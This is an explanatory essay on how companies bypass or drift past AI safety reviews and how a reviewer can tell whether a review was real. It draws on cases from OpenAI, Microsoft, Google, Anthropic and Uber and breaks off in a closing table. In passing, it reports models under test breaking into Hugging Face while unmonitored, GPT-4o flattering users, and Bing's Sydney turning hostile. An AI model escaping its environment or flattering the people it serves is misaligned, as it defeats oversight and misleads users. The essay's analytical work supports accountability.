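# How safety reviews in technology companies are bypassed, and how to judge whether a review was real

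## Safety gates and what counts as a workaround

Many technology companies require a team to complete stated checks and get approval from a named person or body before releasing a product. This requirement is a safety gate. Aircraft makers have needed a government regulator's approval for decades. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, mostly wrote their own gates, beginning around 2021.

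One early safety gate for GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, was a board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation that Madhyamam Online summarized. Microsoft first denied that the tests involved GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation was published.

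It is unclear from public accounts whether someone at Microsoft knowingly broke the rule or thought that a test in one country did not count as a release. In the second case, the test would be a workaround, a way to proceed that follows, or arguably follows, a gate's wording without anyone doing the check the gate is meant to ensure.

### The parts of a gate

A gate has six parts, and people can bypass it at any of them. The trigger is the condition that makes the gate apply, such as "a new frontier model is deployed". The class is the category in which the company places the product, and it determines how much checking follows. The best-known dispute over a class concerns MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. The next three parts are the tests, the threshold at which a result obliges the company to add safeguards or stop, and the person or body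 that decides. The sixth part is the procedure for changing the gate's rules, which is easy to overlook but matters because a company that can rewrite a threshold in launch week can pass the gate without a workaround.

All six appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

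OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, major agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only its staff use, and existing models whose conditions of use change a lot, such as when the company publishes the weights. In unclear cases, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

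The class matters most for smaller releases. Incremental updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, fall under the gate only if their capability rises unexpectedly and significantly. This sensibly avoids repeating weeks of testing for a distilled model, but much depends on what counts as "incremental", and the people who first decide that will often be the people who want to ship.

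OpenAI tests covered models mainly in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what tools allowed in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also studies five other abilities as Research Categories, including long autonomous operation and sandbagging (underperforming in safety tests), but it has set no High or Critical level for them.

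OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" can follow, which can include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. Testers are supposed to approximate the model at its most dangerous by using the highest settings, the best available tooling and a variant that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats one round of results as a lower bound on what users may eventually get the model to do.

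Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, using tools but no human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate.

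Throughout the framework, safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment", because the parts on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Judging by the text, the complaint is fair, since a reviewer can check whether the group made a finding but has little to measure it against.

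The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and may do so without the group. Leadership also accepts any remaining risk and appoints the group's members and chair. The board of directors can reverse a decision. A launch against the group's advice would therefore comply with the framework, even if it looked alarming from outside.

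The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and stays more protective than the rival.

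OpenAI first took a model through the Critical level in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, it had firmer evidence. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had, among other things, built a working attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, reported that it had delayed parts of development and release, and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra on September 3 with a *Safety overview* (2026). An outsider can follow the tests, the threshold and the outcome through these posts, but the advisory group's reasoning is much harder to reconstruct.

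The Deployment Safety Board, the body at issue in the Indian test, was an older and less public gate. Microsoft described it in October 2023, in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. (In the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a threshold is something a test result crosses.) Teams prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product.

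In that description, Microsoft gave no values for the thresholds and did not explain what happened if the two companies disagreed. It said GPT-4 had gone through the process, which is compatible with the Indian story because the board may have reviewed the model after the test and before the general release. A reviewer who hears that a board reviewed a model needs the date of the review and the date the first user outside the company got access.

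### Violation, exemption, workaround, drift

There are four ways a product can go into use without the check its gate required, and they look much the same from outside.

| | The wording of the gate | The check | What the files contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open violation | Someone breaks it | Nobody makes it | No approval, or a false one |
| Exemption | Someone entitled to do so sets it aside for one case | The decider waives or replaces it | A decision with a name, a date and a reason |
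| Workaround | The team keeps to it, or arguably does | Nobody makes it | Apparent compliance |
| Drift | It stays the same while practice or the product changes | It covers less and less | No single decision |

The Indian test could belong in the first row or the third. If the people responsible knew they needed the board's approval and went ahead without it, the test was a violation. If they reasoned that a regional test was not yet a "first release", it was a workaround. An exemption looks unlikely because OpenAI, one of the two partners in the joint arrangement, had reportedly advised against the test. Exemptions given only in conversation also cause trouble, as when people inside OpenAI later disputed whether one GPT-4 model needed the board's approval.

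Drift is harder to find because there is no decision to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring during development on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model could use tools. Nobody was monitoring the model that broke out. OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By this account, the limits on monitoring were reasonable when set but stayed the same as the models became too capable for them. The account is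 OpenAI's own, and it is about the most favorable one the company could give.

### Three questions to ask of any departure

People often disagree about whether something counts as a workaround. A reviewer can learn more by asking whether the team met the purpose of the check by other means, whether anyone recorded the departure from the usual process, and who gained from it.

To judge whether a substitute serves a review's purpose, that purpose has to be stated concretely, and "safety" is too vague. One purpose of the joint board's review was to find out what a model could do before the public had it. Limiting a test to one country helps somewhat because fewer people are exposed to an unreviewed model, but it does not find the model's faults before those people do. A second team running the same evaluations under another name would have met the purpose.

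A record counts if someone authorized to make an exception to the rule made it before the launch. Assurances and later recollections are poor substitutes. In late 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly told the company's board that a safety panel had approved the features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to New Yorker reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. This remains an allegation, but asking for the documentation was the right move and takes almost no effort.

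Gain is the weakest evidence of the three, because nearly every departure from a gate speeds up a launch or saves money. Even drift saves money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, so every unmonitored run had saved the company that expense. A reviewer wants to know whether the person who ruled that the gate did not apply would also have been held responsible for a missed deadline.

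If other work met the review's purpose and the decision was well documented, the departure was in substance an exemption, regardless of who benefited. If neither is true and the launch team made the decision, the company must show that the departure was not a workaround, even if it followed the exact wording of the rule. In cases of drift, there may be nobody to blame, and the fix is to move the boundary.

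### Why gates survive on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures because the outside world expects them, and that doing so earns them legitimacy more than it improves their work. When a structure interferes with daily work, the organization separates the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It keeps the structure visible, lets people work as they see fit, and avoids close inspection, because inspection would expose the gap. Decoupling can happen without bad faith, and it suggests that a reviewer could look at whether anyone ever inspects the checkers' work.

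A dispute from August 2026 shows why an organization chart is not enough to judge a safety review. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under either account, the Safety Advisory Group still exists and receives reports. A reviewer would need to know who now writes those reports and how much time and independence they have.

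Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the classic study of drift. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had seen hot gas damage rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After each flight, they reanalyzed the damage and accepted a little more of it as normal, until a launch in cold weather in January 1986 killed all seven crew members. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. They held the reviews and filled in forms recording a risk that everyone had learned to regard as acceptable, so a complete file is weak evidence against drift.

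Workarounds are closer to what Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, called creative compliance. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), which she wrote with Christopher Whelan, examined how companies and their advisers handled financial rules. Where the law defined a subsidiary precisely, advisers designed companies that the parent controlled but that fell just outside the definition. This took the group's debts off its balance sheet without breaking the rule. McBarnet and Whelan saw that precision can make this easier, because an exact definition shows advisers exactly what to avoid. Vague standards such as "sufficiently minimize" are hard to evade but just as hard to enforce.

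There is a reasonable case that this suspicion is misplaced. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, argued in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that procedures never foresee every situation and that people keep complex systems safe largely by adjusting to what they find. Unions have long known that staff can halt a workplace by following every rule to the letter. OpenAI made sensible adjustments as part of its response to the Hugging Face break-in. After broadly pausing research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, it reviewed them one at a time and decided which could safely resume. A reviewer would be wrong to treat each of those decisions as an evasion, and doing so would teach staff to hide the next one.

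Hollnagel's argument is strongest where people see the results of their adjustments quickly, as nurses and pilots often do. The gates in AI safety frameworks guard against rare and very severe events. A run of uneventful model launches is therefore poor evidence that a skipped check was unnecessary, just as the space shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger disaster were poor evidence that it was safe.

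### Gates with legal force

Some of these gates now have legal backing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, including assessing and reducing their models' most serious risks.

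None of this makes every company promise legally binding. A departure from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, is not automatically a breach of SB 53, because OpenAI designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law. That document, written for California and the EU, counts harm from a single incident as severe above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI's approach there is still exploratory, whereas version 2 of the Preparedness Framework had dropped persuasion. Its scope depends partly on how much computing power went into a model, and OpenAI commits to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. A reviewer therefore first needs to establish which of the two documents contains the promise.

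## Whether the release was counted as a launch

After finding the document that contains a promise, a reviewer next checks whether the company thought the promise covered this product. Whether a gate applies usually depends on a word such as "release", "deployment" or "new model", and the team that wants to ship often chooses what to call the product. If the gate covers launches and the team calls its product a preview, everyone may agree in good faith that the gate does not apply, because the product may really be unfinished.

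Whatever the company called the release, a reviewer can start by finding out who could use the product, whether the company charged for it, and how much its abilities had changed since the last version that passed review. Some of these facts matter more for one label than for another.

| Label | What it implies | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Research preview | The company is still studying the product | How many people had access, and what the company did with their feedback |
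| Experimental, beta | The product is unfinished and may change | The price, the advertising and how long the label lasted |
| New mode of an existing model | The model that passed the gate is still underneath | Scores in the new mode against scores in the mode the company tested, and whether the model itself changed |
| Minor update | Users will notice little difference | What changed in training, and what testers and early users noticed |
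| Not a frontier model | Something stronger has already passed the gate | Abilities in each risk area, because a weaker model overall may be stronger in one |

### Previews, experiments and betas

A beta was once an unfinished version of a product that a software company gave to outside testers. Google kept the label on Gmail from 2004 until July 2009, by which time businesses were paying for the service. The label made little difference, because no required safety review depended on it.

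AI companies prefer the labels "research preview" and "experimental" for their releases. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a free research preview, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Google called its rival chatbot, Bard, an experiment when it opened access in March 2023 after a contested internal review. But a preview can still go through a review. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025, to subscribers paying $200 a month, it published a system card the same day.

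Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on March 25, 2025, first to paying subscribers and within days to free users. By early April it was charging developers for a preview version. Google advertised that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" but published no model card, Fortune (2025) reported. The company had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, and at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

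Tulsee Doshi, a head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. Google wanted feedback before a full launch and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Doshi added that Google had already tested the model for safety, including with adversarial testers. If so, only the report was late.

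Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" the 2024 promise in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But it confirmed to Time magazine that the institute had no access before the March release.

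The comparisons mostly contradict the label. The public could use the model, customers were soon paying for it, and Google advertised it as better than its rivals. The White House promise covered public releases that beat the state of the art, so it applied to this model by Google's own description. That makes the missing report hard to defend, although it does not show that Google skipped any tests. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. If Google had adopted that definition earlier, there would have been little dispute over whether this release counted as a launch.

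OpenAI used a different label that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Nolan reported that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Concentrating effort on the strongest model is reasonable, but o3 and o4-mini came out two days after GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 could also take in far longer documents than OpenAI's earlier models, so its overall rank didn't fully reflect what was new about it.

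### New modes of a tested model

A company can have the same model answer at once, reason for longer, or make many attempts in parallel and pick the best. If a new mode uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the company can argue that its earlier safety tests still hold. That argument is good only if those tests revealed what the model can do in the new mode.

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Pro, and recommended Pro for the most demanding work. The system card covered only Thinking. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and for o3-pro it had referred readers to the o3 system card because both used the same underlying model.

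OpenAI explained its reasoning most fully in the system card for GPT-5. The pro version was GPT-5 Thinking using parallel computing when it answered, so OpenAI considered the results for Thinking "strong proxies" and did not rerun most of the tests. It did run the biology tests on the pro version, because extra computing can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold in biology. This is a sensible rule, but it is unclear whether OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.4 Pro, because it published neither results for that model nor a reason for leaving them out.

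A decent defense is that anyone with access to the ordinary model can query it many times and ask it to choose the best answer, so a review that ignored this possibility would be inadequate whether or not OpenAI sold a Pro version. The Preparedness Framework already calls for testing with the highest settings and the best tooling. But outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's method exactly because they cannot see the model's full reasoning, and the difference in scores between Pro and the ordinary model can be large. Outside researchers who had meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead and noticed a marked improvement. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools.

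Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had asked only that OpenAI say so if it skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would have been similar. The omission for GPT-5.4 Pro looks more like poor documentation than a serious danger, since OpenAI's filters for biological and chemical misuse probably covered both versions. A reviewer with inside access could resolve most of the uncertainty by asking what settings the testers used for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If those settings included many parallel attempts, the Thinking results are probably a sound proxy for Pro.

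Google's update to Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode of Gemini, is a harder case. Google released it on February 12, 2026, to subscribers on its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and companies. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with colored-grid puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its safety framework to evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

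The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model for those seven days.

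The comparison with 31.1% overstates the jump because it sets a slow mode against an ordinary one. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous Deep Think in November 2025, and the rise from there to 84.6% is still a material increase in the ordinary sense. Circumstantial evidence also supports the inference about the underlying model. Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its ordinary mode, which suggests that much of the gain came from a better model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation. Google could settle the question by stating which weights Deep Think used on February 12.

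Even if Google's first reply was accurate, it did not address the change in performance, which was what the trigger depended on. The second reply is better, because Google had committed to making evaluations and unpublished ones might satisfy the framework. But nobody outside the company can judge whether they were adequate. Google had also treated an earlier version of the mode differently, giving it its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). A reviewer should judge the February release against version 3.0 of the framework, because Google DeepMind did not publish version 3.1 until April 17.

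### Minor updates

Later training can change a model a great deal even when pretraining, the first stage, hardly improves. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after that stage. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A small increase in version number is therefore weak evidence that a model changed little.

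An update may also change a model's behavior in ways that capability tests will not detect. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon found it sycophantic because it praised poor ideas, endorsed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's review of a model update. The update went through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by expert testers, and a comparison in which a small group of users tried the new version. It scored well and the users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the scores and the users' response, despite the testers' impressions,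 and later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update was reviewed, and it probably complied with the Preparedness Framework, which does not track sycophancy. The weakness was in the criteria for blocking a launch. Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and concluded that no launch is really small. When a team calls an update minor, a reviewer should read the testers' comments as well as their scores and find out what the team changed in training.

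### The case for previews

Another of OpenAI's remedies was an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try an update before everyone else. The GPT-4o episode is a good argument for this kind of preview. Users noticed within days a problem the company's tests had missed, and volunteers might have noticed it with far fewer people exposed.

Previews have other honest uses. Calling a model experimental warns developers that it may change or disappear, so they can avoid building anything important on it. Previews are also often less risky, since the company can limit use and withdraw a hosted model quickly.

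These advantages are greatest for faults that ordinary users notice and the company can reverse, and much smaller for the risks that safety frameworks cover. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon will not be put off by the word "experimental" and is unlikely to send feedback. Wanting early feedback is also no reason to hold back test results the company already has. Google could reasonably reply that a full card takes time to write and that the model was still changing, but a short interim card on the day of release would have met both concerns.

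### Uber's supervised cars

The same kind of argument arose over self-driving cars. On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos with its self-driving system. Twenty companies held California permits to test autonomous vehicles, but Uber had not applied for one. State law defined autonomous technology as able to drive without "active physical control or monitoring" by a person. Uber argued that its cars could not yet do this, because an employee supervised from behind the wheel, and it compared them to cars with advanced driver assistance.

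This was an arguable reading of that one phrase, but it fit the permit system as a whole much less well. California's testing rules at the time required a trained driver in every test car, so if having a supervising driver had been enough to exempt a car from the rules, hardly any test would have needed a permit. The permit also carried duties that mattered for safety, such as reporting crashes and the times a driver had to take over from the system.

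On the first day, the Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to stop. Uber refused, and a week later the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, then obtained a California permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the supervising driver was looking away from the road. A California permit might not have prevented her death, but the crash showed how much Uber's argument had depended on the driver's attention.

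The department could act against Uber because a public rule defined what needed a permit and an official body had the authority to interpret it. No such rule or body existed for most AI releases before 2026.

### What "deploy" means in California law

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition has no exception for previews or betas, and it applies regardless of price or number of users. Separate provisions cover internal use.

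Under one exception, giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. This plainly covers outside safety testers. A company might try to stretch it to cover a public preview by arguing that the point of a preview is to learn how the model performs. The text does not specify whether the developer's or the user's purpose counts. The argument would be weak for a model that customers pay for and use in their own work, and somewhat stronger for a free trial with a fixed end date and a plan for using the results.

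A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Each developer has a lot of discretion in deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it must describe its method in its framework in advance and follow it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

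The law took effect in January 2026, after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro but before the Deep Think update. If the update ran on a new or substantially modified frontier model, Google had to publish a transparency report on February 12, and a model card published a week later would have been late. If the update was Gemini 3 Pro in a slower mode, whether a report was due depends on how Google's framework defines a substantial modification. In both cases, the duty applies only if the model counts as a frontier model.

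### A trigger based on computing power

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it through a series of updates. The law firm Orrick predicted in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2025) that more models would cross the threshold over time.

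Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Many used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

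Under the statute, a Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic does not have to issue a transparency report when it deploys one, and the law encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents involving one. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and the law's whistleblower provisions protect its safety staff when they report catastrophic dangers from any of its general-purpose models, including the smaller ones. These provisions may apply to Anthropic because, as a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out, Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the company's largest models are above the threshold.

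The evidence points to drift rather than a deliberate workaround, although Anthropic benefits from having fewer legal duties. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed to train capable models, which every developer wants whether or not a law exists. A company trying to evade the rule would have reason to size its training runs to finish just under 10^26 operations, and "considerably less" does not fit that pattern. Anthropic also volunteered the information. Six months earlier, in a proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) had recommended a trigger ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and warned that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually be necessary. Internal plans that set a model's training budget by reference to the legal limit would be good reason to reconsider this conclusion.

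When California was still considering what to regulate, LawAI, a legal research organization, warned that more efficient algorithms and distillation could leave models that deserved attention below a fixed compute threshold, and urged the state to include a way to update the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let a regulator adjust which developers the law covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and the Legislature would then have to pass any change. European officials have more room to act because the EU's threshold is lower and they can designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains.

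Replacing the compute figure with a capability test would create a different problem, because a developer can estimate computing power before training but learns what a model can do only afterward, and has some control over how thoroughly it tests. The department has to consider both whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. For now, a reviewer looking at a model below 10^26 operations should check the developer's voluntary framework, where the trigger may depend on what the model can do.

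## Whether a limited rollout was already a launch

Even when everyone agrees that a model is new and powerful enough to need a review, a company can release it so gradually that no single day looks like the launch. Online services release much of their software through staged rollouts like this, usually for good reasons. The company gives a product to selected users or a small share of all users, watches what happens, and then extends it to more people. Fortune (2025) described how this works for an AI model. A small group of internal testers might try it first, and the company would assess the results before giving a larger group access.

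A fault that appears when 1% of users have the product harms far fewer people than the same fault at 100%, and the company learns of it sooner than if it had kept testing in private. The company can also withdraw a model it hosts, but not one whose weights it has published. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. It could have stopped between sizes, but it could not have taken back the versions people had already downloaded.

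### How small steps avoid a gate

Suppose a company requires safety approval for "launches", and a team starts by releasing its product to 1% of users in one country. The team calls this a test, and tests need no approval because they produce the evidence that approval will later depend on. Nothing alarming happens, so the team moves to 5%, then 20%, then everyone. Each time, people ask only whether the product is ready for more users, not whether it should be in use at all. If a review happens near the end, the reviewers have to argue for taking a working product away from millions of people, which is much harder than arguing for a delay.

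The product can also change during a limited rollout. If the team compares each version only with the one before, it may end up with a completely different model without ever making a change that seemed big enough to review. A reviewer should compare the current version and audience with those that last passed review, however many changes came in between.

### GPT-4 on Bing in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, under the code name Sydney. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, later said it was developed through gradual iterations, from a language model Microsoft had helped build to the best one OpenAI had produced. Sometime before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model in India without clearance from its joint safety board with OpenAI.

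In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times that, according to some staff, Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it adequately. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this, and found the complaint thin. But the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey also described the unapproved test and found that Sam Altman had not told OpenAI's board about it, according to a summary of Hagey's book excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The New Yorker later reported that Tasha McCauley, a board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam Online. Microsoft has since confirmed the test.

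These accounts partly conflict. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, yet its leadership reportedly did not know about it at the time. The advice may have come from people below the leadership, or it may have concerned the Bing chatbot in general. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

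Even if a regional test was not a "first release", the review trigger Microsoft described in October 2023 also covered "downstream deployment", which very likely included putting GPT-4 into a search engine used by the public. But Microsoft wrote that description after the test, so a reviewer would need the wording that applied at the time.

The Indian trial also did a poor job of finding faults. On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned hostile and had replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled what American users saw three months later. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that the customer service representative on the forum did not seem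 to know which product the users meant.

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to a limited set of users, and the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Parakhin said the earlier tests had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had begun testing in India with "earlier models", but the tests could have moved to GPT-4 later, so it is unclear which model Gupta was using. Either way, a trial meant to find faults had apparently found one, but the report did not reach the people preparing the next stage.

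Microsoft did review the product before the February preview. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and developed ways to measure and reduce them. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, defended the open preview by saying that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". His argument has some merit, since Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment", according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. It also found that very long chats confused the model, and it soon capped their length. But Scott's argument is weaker for a problem that users outside the lab had already reported.

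OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Minutes later, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). A reviewer who treated the announcement as the launch would date the launch at least five weeks too late, and the error would be larger if the Indian test counts.

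### What a quiet test can prove

Even if a company reads every complaint, a small rollout stage can reveal only fairly common problems. Suppose each of *n* users independently has the same chance *p* of a serious incident. The chance that none of them has one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If nobody has an incident, the company can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true rate. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

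If 1,000 testers have no incidents, the company can rule out incident rates above 0.3%, or about one user in 333. That is useful for ordinary faults, since a problem that affects one user in 100 would almost certainly appear in a group that size, but the test would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in a million.

| Users in the stage | Upper bound on the rate if nothing goes wrong | Expected cases of a one-in-a-million harm | Chance of seeing at least one |
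|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
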